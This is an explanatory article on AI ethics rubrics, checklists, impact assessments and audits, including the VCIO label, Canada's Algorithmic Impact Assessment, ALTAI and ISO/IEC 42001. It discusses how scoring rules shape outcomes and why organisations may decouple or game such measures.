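# AI ethics rubrics, scores and audits, and their effect on how AI systems are built

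## From ethical principles to things that can be scored

AI ethics rubrics, checklists and audits are methods for judging an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against ethical criteria such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Companies use them on their own products, some governments require them by law, and outside researchers apply them and publish the results. The technology industry calls this work responsible AI. The methods are based on the expectation that engineers will build a product differently if they must answer specific questions about it than if they have only read a statement of values.

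### The principles of the late 2010s

Statements of values came first. Google and the software company SAP published theirs in 2018. The European Commission's expert group on AI followed in April 2019, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in May. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and Britain.

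The 84 documents largely named the same principles, but the same word could mean different things. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Transparency meant releasing source code in some documents and admitting a system's limits in others. Some recommendations were also in tension, such as collecting larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias and giving people more control over their data.

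Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that agreement on ethical principles hid disputes about what they meant. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can hold different versions of them rationally and in good faith, and each version leads to different requirements. In hiring software, one engineer may take fairness to mean that identical CVs get identical scores, and another that men and women reach the shortlist at equal rates. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other, and developers had to choose between them because the principles didn't specify which to use.

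Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, where broad ethical principles do guide practice. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have centuries of professional norms, tested ways of turning a principle into a rule, and boards that can take away a licence. AI developers had nothing comparable. Mittelstadt also found it hard to dismiss the suspicion that companies were publishing principles to put off regulation. Even a member of the Commission's own expert group called its guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague", according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) by Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues. *From What to How* (2019) described a fragile consensus on what ethical AI should be, and a large gap between that and knowing how to build it.

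### Checklists, assessments, rubrics, audits and indexes

Many tools now aim to fill that gap. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) places them between principles, which are too abstract to apply directly, and mathematical definitions of fairness, which take a lot of expertise to use. According to Papademas and colleagues, the OECD's catalogue listed 938 tools by July 2025, including software and training courses as well as checklists and assessment forms. Responsible AI policies have also become more common in companies, with the share of businesses that have none falling from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

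A **checklist** is a list of questions or steps to complete, usually without a score. For example, a product team might confirm before launch that it has tested its CV-screening model separately on men and women. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a checklist with 48 practitioners, the people who build or manage AI systems, from 12 technology companies. Their *AI Fairness Checklist* covers six stages of a product's life, from first idea to monitoring after launch. Teams use it to work out whom the system could harm, define fairness criteria, test the prototype against them and keep testing afterwards. It has no score or pass mark, and it comes with a warning that completing the items will not guarantee fairness. Most other checklists of the time used yes-or-no questions,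 which Madaio and colleagues thought made hard decisions look like simple compliance.

An **impact assessment** is a structured questionnaire on whom a system may harm and what the organisation will do about it. For example, a housing department that wants to buy software for ranking applicants writes down which applicants the software could wrongly reject and how they could appeal. Some versions produce a score. Impact assessments are modelled on environmental law, which requires US federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect its surroundings. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to public agencies that use automated decisions. Under their proposal, an agency would disclose a system before acquiring it, assess the likely harms, take public comments and give outside researchers access. People affected could challenge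 an inadequate assessment. They contrasted this with the data protection assessments that European law requires, which organisations need not publish.

A **rubric** is a list of criteria with a rule for scoring how fully each is met. Each observable item it scores is an **indicator**. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives AI companies' written safety policies a percentage score on each criterion. A promise of annual outside audits scores higher than a remark that outside experts might take part.

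An **audit** is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria. For example, an auditor might give a hiring model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores. Social scientists have long tested human employers the same way, by sending them identical applications under different names. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) calls this kind of narrow test a bias audit, and distinguishes it from a regulatory inspection, which covers the whole system and the people and procedures around it. A bias audit needs only the system's inputs and outputs, while an inspection needs the owner's cooperation. People use "audit" for both, so a company that announces it has passed an audit may have tested only for gender bias and not for any other kind of discrimination.

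Audits also differ in who carries them out. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes internal audits, in which a company's staff check a system against the company's declared principles before release. Staff have better access than outsiders, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the public does not regard them as independent. External auditors can be researchers, journalists, specialist firms or regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that New York City employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. A **re-audit** repeats an earlier audit to see whether the system has changed.

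An **index** applies one rubric to many organisations and publishes the scores side by side. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, scores the developers of large AI models on how much they disclose about training data, computing power and effects after release.

The tools differ most in how far the answers travel from the people who gave them.

| Tool | Who fills it in | Who checks it | Who sees the result |
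|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The team that builds the system | Often nobody outside the team | The team and its managers |
| Impact assessment | The organisation that builds or buys the system | Nobody, a regulator or outside researchers, depending on the scheme | The organisation; in some schemes the public |
| Rubric | Whoever does the scoring, inside or outside | A second scorer, if there is one | Whoever commissioned it, or anyone if the scorer publishes |
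| Internal audit | The company's own auditors | Senior management | Management, seldom outsiders |
| External audit | An outside auditor | A regulator, if a law requires the audit | The client, the regulator or the public |
| Index | Researchers who score many organisations | The organisations themselves, if the researchers invite corrections | Anyone |

Publication can also be partial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of the leading AI companies in which boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while other outsiders could get a summary or a redacted version.

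### Four levels of outcome

Any of these tools can change what people notice, what they decide, how the system behaves, and what happens to the people it affects. A hypothetical case shows how much these effects can differ.

A company is building a model that reads CVs and picks a shortlist, and its team works through a fairness checklist. At the item on datasets, an engineer points out that the model learns from the company's past hiring decisions, and that the company has mostly hired men. Nobody had raised this before, so the checklist has changed what the team notices.

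The team may still decide to do nothing about it, because launch is three weeks away and better data would take three months to collect. Under the *AI Fairness Checklist* of Madaio et al., a team whose prototype fails the fairness criteria should revise it or, if that is not possible, document why, make contingency plans and consider abandoning the project. A team can therefore complete the item honestly by writing down its reasons, making contingency plans and considering whether to stop, without changing the model.

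Suppose the team deletes the applicants' sex from the data. This is a real decision and will look good in the project's records, but the model's behaviour may hardly change, because a career break or the name of a women's college provides much the same information. Somebody has to run the model to find out. If it shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women both before and after the deletion, women are still being selected at half the rate of men.

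The team then waits for the better data and retrains the model, which now shortlists 300 men and 270 women, so the women's rate is 90% of the men's. The system behaves differently, but whether any woman is better off depends on the recruiters. If they read only the top 50 names, and the 120 additional women all rank lower, the same people get interviews as before.

If a model does better on a later fairness test, the checklist may not be the reason. The supplier may have shipped a new version, or a lawyer may have complained. Disclosure can also be mistaken for a change in the model. A company that starts publishing the sources of its training data has made a decision, possibly an important one, but has not changed the model by doing so. A rising transparency score is therefore evidence of what companies choose to reveal, and any effect on their products needs separate evidence.

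Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, use a similar scheme in an interview study of people who design and govern AI systems against human trafficking. They follow a concern from perception through judgement and action to "materialisation", the point at which it becomes part of the technology or of the rules around it. They observe that a worry about privacy may shape a conversation without changing how the system operates. Their scheme stops roughly where the CV model starts to behave differently, so it leaves out what happens to applicants. They also argue that people work out what a principle means while they handle particular data and particular users, which contradicts the usual account in which principles are settled first and implemented later. In their view, people's profession and workplace shape which problems they can see. If so, two teams with the same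 checklist may notice different things, and a problem can go unnoticed before anyone has to decide whether to act on it.

### What each kind of study can observe

Berman and colleagues distinguish a tool's usability from its effectiveness, which are easy to confuse. Usability is how easily people can work with the tool, and effectiveness is whether using it causes the outcome its designers wanted in a given setting. A team can find a checklist clear, quick and pleasant to use and still ship the same model it would have shipped without the checklist.

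Most research on the subject consists of talking to practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap, and only two ran controlled experiments. The paper includes only studies with human participants, so it leaves out tests of the products themselves.

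In an **experiment**, researchers give a tool to some participants and not to others, ideally at random, and compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the comparison informative because the tool is then the only systematic difference between the groups. Researchers can observe what participants notice and decide on a set task, and if the task includes building a model, they can test the model too. The weakness is that an engineer working alone for an hour on a practice dataset has no launch date or manager, and Berman and colleagues warn that a tool that can work under such conditions may have no impact inside a company.

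Interviews and surveys reach people working in real jobs under real deadlines. They are good evidence of what practitioners notice and the reasons they give for their decisions. They are weaker evidence of the decisions themselves, because people forget and tend to present themselves well. They give only secondhand evidence about the system, because they may record an engineer's belief that a model became fairer but don't measure the model.

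A **case study** follows one organisation or system in detail. A researcher with access to meetings and documents can trace a concern from when someone raises it to a change in the product, in a setting with the deadlines and managers that experiments leave out. But a case study can't show what the same organisation would have done without the tool, and organisations that let researchers in may be unusually proud of their record.

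Before-and-after comparisons measure the same thing twice, such as a product's error rate before and after an audit. Researchers can observe the system directly instead of relying on people's memories, but they can't easily tell what caused a change, because products improve for many reasons. A comparison group helps isolate the audit's effect. Suppose the error rate of an audited product falls from 30% to 10%, while that of similar unaudited products falls from 30% to 20%. Researchers would credit the audit with 10 percentage points of improvement, not 20. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the audit. It understates the effect if the makers of the unaudited products also read the audit and fixed their own products.

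A **compliance count** records how many organisations did what a rule or promise required, such as posting an audit on their website. It takes little work and covers many organisations. It shows only whether a firm visibly complied, and a firm can post an audit of a model that it never altered. A missing audit may mean that the firm is ignoring the rule or that it has concluded the rule does not apply to it.

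None of these methods can easily measure how a system affects people. Measuring the CV model's effects would require the employer's records of who got interviews and jobs, over a period long enough to allow comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this kind of work algorithmic impact evaluation, and its example is a Stanford study of a risk-scoring tool used by the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

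## How rubrics are designed and scored

A rubric designer has to turn a word such as "transparency" into items a scorer can check, then combine the results into a verdict. The second step involves as many ethical choices as the first, even though it looks like arithmetic.

### From a value to a letter grade

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out one of the most detailed schemes, the VCIO model, named for its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. The group chose transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability as its six values.

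Its worked example for transparency has three criteria and twelve indicators. One criterion is that the developer discloses where its datasets came from. One indicator for that criterion is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. The best answer is comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, with version control. Logging through an intermediary, such as the data supplier, ranks lower, and no logging ranks last. The scorer picks the answer that fits the system.

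The group acknowledges that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. In its example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both want good water quality, but drinkers want less phosphate than the fish population needs. Choosing phosphate as the indicator doesn't settle whose standard of water quality to use. The same problem arises with AI, so the group wants the people affected to negotiate the items at every level.

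One of the group's own sample items shows how hard this is. The item covers whether developers have checked the training data for bias, and its top answer requires both demographic parity and equality of odds. Demographic parity means the system accepts the same share of each group. Equality of odds means it accepts qualified people at the same rate in each group, and unqualified people at the same rate in each group. Suppose 50% of one group qualifies and 30% of another, and the system accepts 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people in both. It then accepts 45% of the first group and 31% of the second, which breaks demographic parity. Whenever the groups qualify at different rates, only a system that can't tell qualified people from unqualified ones meets both conditions. A company that used this item as written could seldom earn the top mark honestly, though the group describes its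 sample items as work in progress.

The scores appear on a label modelled on the energy labels of household appliances, with a letter from A to G for each value. The letters describe the system, not its use, so software that predicts reoffending gets the same letters whether a parole board uses it or a social worker uses it to plan someone's return from prison. A separate grid sorts uses into five classes by the intensity of possible harm and by how much people depend on the decision. Uses in class 0 need no ethical review, and uses in class 4 should not be automated. A regulator could then demand, for example, at least a B for transparency in class 3.

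### Adding up the scores

Combining twelve indicators into one letter grade requires a rule, and the AI Ethics Impact Group compared two. The first is averaging, as in school grades, where a good test makes up for a bad one. The second is setting minimum requirements, as in water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group recommended minimum requirements because it regards every indicator as necessary. Checking a system for bias, for example, does no good if the company ignores the results.

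An invented example shows how much depends on the scoring rule. A benefits agency wants software that flags suspicious applications for a fraud check, and flagged applicants wait weeks for their money. A reviewer scores the system from 0 to 10 on five items. It scores lowest on equal error rates because it wrongly flags disabled applicants three times as often as everyone else. Under the agency's policy, a system with an overall score of 6 or more can launch, one with at least 4 but below 6 goes back for repairs, and the agency abandons anything below 4.

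| Item | Score | Equal weights | Weights by harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 9 | 20% | 10% |
| Security | 9 | 20% | 10% |
| Documentation | 8 | 20% | 10% |
| Appeals | 7 | 20% | 30% |
| Equal error rates across groups | 2 | 20% | 40% |

The three rules give three verdicts on the same system:

- **Simple average:** (9 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2) / 5 = 7.0, so the system launches.
- **Weighted average:** 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 5.5, so it goes back for repairs.
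- **Worst item decides:** 2, so the agency abandons it.

Different weights can also move the score in the opposite direction. An agency more worried about data leaks could put 40% on privacy, 30% on security and 10% on each of the rest, and the same system would score 8.0.

The scoring rule also determines which improvements raise the overall score. Under the simple average, raising the documentation score from 8 to 10 adds 0.4 points, and so does raising the score for equal error rates from 2 to 4. Better documentation might take a week, while fixing the error rates might take months and new data. If the overall score is instead the lowest item score, better documentation adds nothing, and the team can only raise its score by working on the error rates.

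Grading a system by its worst item also has drawbacks. The AI Ethics Impact Group concedes that a company has little reason to improve any item beyond the minimum for its letter grade, and suggests adding a "+" for systems that exceed it on several items. A single scoring mistake can also lower the whole grade, though it would barely change an average. If a scorer wrongly fails 2% of adequate items, and the mistakes are independent, a system that is adequate on every item has an 18% chance of failing a ten-item rubric and a 64% chance of failing a fifty-item one.

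A later version of the VCIO model mostly returned to averages. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, wrote it up as a specification for industry, with a working group that included staff from Siemens, SAP and BASF. The scorer converts each indicator's letter to a number, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, and takes the rounded average of the indicators under each criterion. A few indicators can override the average. A G on a "negative anchor" gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" gives it an A.

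This is a sensible compromise within a criterion, but the specification has no anchors for the next level up, where the scorer averages the criteria into a letter for the value. The three criteria for fairness are fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A product with a G on the first and an A on the other two averages (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C. Its developer could have done nothing to prevent discrimination and still sell it with a middling grade for fairness. Under a strict minimum rule, it would get a G. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. Most buyers would not guess that two-thirds of a fairness grade concerns labour conditions and the environment.

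### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. Its departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the requirement covers even software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision.

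The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risk. Each answer carries points, and the points for the risk answers add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
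| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The score here mostly measures what is at stake, so a high score is not the same as a bad VCIO grade. A carefully built system for deciding refugee claims would score higher than a careless one for camping permits. The number of points assigned to each area also reflects a judgement. The data a system uses can contribute up to 55 points, slightly more than its effects on people's rights, health and finances, and almost four times as much as the algorithm.

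A department that scores at least 80% of the available mitigation points gets 15% off its raw impact score, and a department that scores less gets no deduction. The published maximum is 77 points, so a department needs at least 62 to qualify. The consultation questions are worth only 10 points, which means a department that consulted nobody could still score 67, or 87%, and get the deduction.

The final percentage puts the project on one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that. Suppose the invented benefits system has a raw score of 98 points, which is 58% of 169 and puts it on Level III. If the agency has 62 mitigation points, it deducts 15% of the raw score, or 14.7 points. That leaves 83.3 points, or 49.3%, which moves the system down to Level II.

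A raw score of 60% would have fallen only to 51% and stayed at Level III. The deduction for mitigation lowers a project's level only if its raw score is just above a boundary, at roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 58% or 76% to 88%.

For the projects it does affect, a good deal hangs on it, because each level brings its own duties. They are in an appendix to the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which in its April 2023 text included these:

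| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | System documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

In the benefits example, one mitigation point determines whether software may reject an applicant with no human involved. If the department earned that point, its deputy head, the most senior civil servant there, would also no longer have to approve the system.

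Other duties rise with the level. Level I projects need no outside review, Level II projects need at least one expert reviewer and Level IV projects at least two. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. A department can lower a project's level only by completing a new assessment with updated information, not by carrying out these duties.

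The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload list a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, so the final score was also 30. This put the system at Level I, the lowest level, which requires neither peer review nor notice to clients.

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient for risk questions, where not knowing about a risk counts the same as not having it. A team that never checked how its system treats disabled applicants could therefore be placed on a lower level than a team that checked and found a problem.

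Departments complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* twice, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and publish the second version. They can practise in between, because the online form displays a running score and the government invites people in the instructions to use it as often as they need. This can help an honest team find out early which design choices increase the risk, but a less honest team can use it to find out which answers lower the impact level.

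### Checklists and management standards

Many instruments have no score. In July 2020, the European Commission's expert group turned its 2019 principles into a list of questions called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It covers seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and fairness, and organisations use it voluntarily to assess their own systems. One question is whether the organisation has set up procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. The benefits agency could truthfully answer yes even though its software wrongly flags claims from disabled applicants, because the question covers only whether procedures exist.

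Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, describes Deon as an open-source command-line program for adding an ethics checklist to a project. A programmer types one command, and Deon creates a file of tick-box items on data collection, storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. Teams can replace the items with their own. Mim classes Deon as a guidance tool, in contrast to analysis tools such as Aequitas, which calculate fairness measures from a model's results. Deon never runs the model and does not verify that a ticked item was done. But the file is stored with the code, so if the team uses version control, anyone with access can see who ticked each item and when.

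ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations, like the older ones for quality and information security. To be certified, a company needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, a way of assessing risks, and regular internal checks. An outside certifier examines whether the company has these and follows them. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) point out in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* that the standard also requires organisations to assess how their systems could affect individuals and societies, including people's rights and life opportunities.

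The certificate covers a company's process, not its product. A certified company could assess its benefits software, record the threefold gap in error rates, have a manager accept the risk in writing, and sell the software, while an uncertified company could have a fairer product. The AI Ethics Impact Group had warned that relying only on process requirements invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The group still considered such requirements useful because a fixed technical test works poorly for values that people dispute or that change with the setting, and its own indicators combine process requirements with technical tests.

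### Who scores, on what evidence, and with what consequences

The instruments also differ in what surrounds the questions.

| Instrument | Who does the assessment | Evidence | Can a bad result stop a release? | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCIO label | The maker or an outside body | A match with one of the ranked answers | Only if a regulator or buyer sets a minimum | Yes, as a label |
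| Canada's assessment | The department that runs the system | Documents, on request | No, but higher levels need higher approval | Yes |
| ALTAI | The organisation itself | Its own answers | No | No duty to publish |
| Deon | The programmers | A tick | Only if the team makes that a rule | Only if the project's files are |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certifier | Records of the organisation's procedures | No, though a customer may insist on a certificate | The certificate, seldom the findings |

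Teams that score themselves have the most to gain from a good result. An outside scorer has less at stake but may read an item differently. In the VCIO scheme, one scorer might call a set of data records "comprehensive" where another sees gaps, which changes the letter grade. Researchers can measure inter-rater agreement by having two people score the same system separately and calculating how often they match. Paying an outside scorer also creates a risk of conflicts of interest. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the company or, where the company pays for the audit, if strict safeguards prevent such conflicts.

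Lam and colleagues also distinguish between evidence from direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, and evidence from indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor judges whether the tests and records are good enough. They prefer indirect verification, partly because it is more efficient for large audits and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may struggle to judge their own work impartially. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. All of them are affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they know the practical constraints but have a commercial interest in a method that scales. For the benefits software, an indirect audit would catch the gap in error rates only if the agency had tested disabled applicants separately or the audit criteria required it to.

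A bad score can block a release only if somebody has set a pass mark. Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from impact assessments on this basis. An impact assessment can end in an open list of risks, while their kind of audit must end in a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, so that others can act on it. The criteria must be "jointly satisfied", so a system that fails one criterion fails the audit. Canada's assessment has no failing score. Even a system with all 169 points could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it, whereas the VCIO grid reserves its top class for uses that nobody should automate. A rubric can also produce a number and leave readers to judge it. New York City's hiring audits do this with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group.

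Canadian departments must post their answers on a government website, which lets outsiders check them. According to Lam and colleagues, most private auditors publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. They propose making at least partial disclosure a condition of the audit. Researchers who compile company indexes avoid the problem by scoring what companies have already made public or agree to disclose.

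Published scores are comparable only while the questions stay the same, and they rarely do. An earlier edition of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so a raw score of 60 from that edition doesn't mean the same as a 60 today. But questions that stay the same can become outdated. Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024), in *RAI Guidelines*, criticise checklists for being static while laws and research change, and for rarely being based on regulation. Software also often lacks upkeep, as only 20 of the 62 open-source fairness projects Mim examined had active maintainers.

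Designers of AI ethics rubrics seldom explain where their questions came from. By 2021, researchers had counted 38 methods of AI impact assessment, which varied widely in topic and format. Bogucka and colleagues found that few of these had public records of how they were designed, and fewer still had published evaluations. They developed their own template over five versions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They then filled it in for a real product, an app that supports meetings, and 13 people judged the report more complete than one based on the usual structure. This is evidence about the form's quality, but they did not test whether it changed how developers built the app.

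## Why a score might or might not change behaviour

A question on a form can affect a product only if somebody reads it, acts differently and gets the change approved by whoever controls the budget and the launch date. There are reasonable arguments that rubrics help people do this, but older research on organisations suggests several ways they fail.

### Arguments for an effect

The simplest argument that a rubric changes behaviour is that people overlook things, and a written question prompts them to look. Suppose the invented benefits agency's software wrongly flags 9% of honest disabled applicants and 3% of other honest applicants. If 5% of honest applicants are disabled, the overall rate is 3.3%, so engineers who track only that rate will see almost nothing wrong. A rubric item that requires a separate rate for each group would show them the gap. But this helps only if the team didn't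 already know about the problem, and only if the rubric's designers thought of it. A long list may also draw attention away from problems it omits.

A rubric can also give staff grounds to object. Mittelstadt points out that employees who put the public interest ahead of their company's often suffer serious personal consequences. If an engineer wants to delay a launch because the software seems unfair, a manager can overrule that as an opinion. But if company policy forbids launching with a failed rubric item, the engineer can report a breach, and the manager has to break the rule openly or get it changed. This argument is much stronger for a rubric with a pass mark than for a checklist that a team can complete by writing down its reasons.

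Published scores also let outsiders compare products. An employer who can't test ten CV-screening products can still read their scores, and vendors with low scores may lose customers. Comparison affects choices in some markets. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster) found that the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings affected admissions decisions by both students and schools. The people most affected by AI systems often have no such choice. A benefits claimant, for example, can't switch to an agency with fairer software. These people depend on journalists, regulators or buyers to act for them. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. Only some of the audits led to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule.

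### Decoupling and rituals of verification

A company can adopt a rubric and carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, a term that goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Researchers observing organisations had kept finding that staff broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made evaluations too vague to matter. These findings conflicted with the usual theory at the time, which was that organisations set up departments, policies and procedures because these coordinate the work.

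Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt the structures society considers proper. When pollution became a public issue, for example, organisations added environmental programmes. Adopting such structures brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But following the rules that come with them closely often conflicts with efficiency, so organisations keep the formal structure separate from the daily work. They also inspect less and rely on everyone's good faith, because close inspection would expose the gap between the two.

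An AI company whose customers ask about fairness has a reason to set up a review board and a checklist, and a reason to stop them from delaying launches. Even if everyone is honest, a team can fill in the checklist in the last week before launch, when it is too late to change the model, and a busy reviewer can accept the answers without running any tests.

If this is right, the growing number of companies with responsible AI policies is poor evidence about their products, because companies would adopt policies whether or not they meant to follow them. Only examining the work or the product could show which companies do. Decoupling should also be easiest where outsiders reward the policy and can't see the results. A bank will soon notice if its credit model loses money, but may never notice that the model turns down reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood.

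The accounting scholar Michael Power doubted that audits close this gap. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could seldom judge teaching or treatment directly, so they checked whether each organisation had a system for controlling its own quality. Organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted, and the public was reassured even though nobody had examined the work itself. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a company's management system, is open to the same objection.

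Checking records is still useful, since a company with no record of testing for bias probably never tested. Power's book is an interpretation of British institutions and doesn't measure how often audits fail, but it gives a reason to ask whether an AI audit involved running the system or only checking records.

### Working to the measure

Decoupling describes a score that has too little effect on the work, but a score tied to money or reputation can also have a large effect of the wrong kind. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, careful teams tend to write more documentation when nobody is rewarded for it, so documentation is then a fair sign of care. Once it earns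 points, careless teams have a reason to write it too, which makes it a weaker sign.

Law schools are the best-known case of scores changing behaviour. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used "reactivity" to mean people changing their behaviour because they are being measured. For related work, covered in ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members. They found that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and many spent heavily on it.

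Schools commonly broke the rank down into its components and worked on the ones they could most easily control. They set targets for their students' test scores and grades. Some moved applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes that the formula left out, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate.

These law schools changed whom they admitted and how they spent their money, which is good evidence that public scores can alter real decisions but much weaker evidence that they improve them. Law schools compete every year for the same students under one dominant ranking, while AI companies face many rubrics that few of their customers read. AI companies will therefore probably game their scores less, but also improve less. Still, some vendors of face-analysis software responded to audits in a similar way, improving only on the tasks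 that outside auditors had tested.

Measuring outcomes directly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The benefits agency can't shrink the gap in its error rates by writing better documents, but it could do so by wrongly flagging more applicants who aren't disabled, which helps nobody. A well-designed rubric would therefore score each group's error rate as well as the gap.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

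Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine is about what surrounds a set of principles, and most of it applies to rubrics as well.

A doctor has a fiduciary duty to a patient, meaning a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. Developers in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders, and AI development has no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first.

Medicine has a long record of failures that led to clearer rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the American rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history. They work in large teams and may never see the people their systems harm, and this distance makes unethical conduct more likely.

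Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies, so doctors seldom have to rely on a general principle alone. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly studied them in universities. These methods bring ethical questions into the design process, but they don't show how far the finished product reflects the answers.

Patients can sue a doctor for malpractice, while the professional bodies for computing can do little more than expel a member, who can then carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional conduct which found that merely having a code of ethics made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

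Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further and called AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. One reply is that several existing guidelines already contain the alternative Munn recommends. Another reply, aimed at Mittelstadt, is that principles also work by changing a profession's culture. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to change that. A doctor who believes in the principle makes sure that the patient understands the operation before signing the consent form, while one who doesn't just collects the signature. If AI developers are similar, a checklist will work better in a company whose staff already care about its purpose, and staff who think it pointless will resent it and cut corners.

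The reply is plausible, but we can't tell from medicine how much the principle achieved by itself, because ethics committees, consent rules and lawsuits were encouraging the same behaviour. The reply is also compatible with much of what Mittelstadt recommends, including independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems. The two sides disagree mostly about whether principles have much effect before there is any enforcement. Governments have since passed laws on AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, so developers face more legal accountability than they did in 2019.

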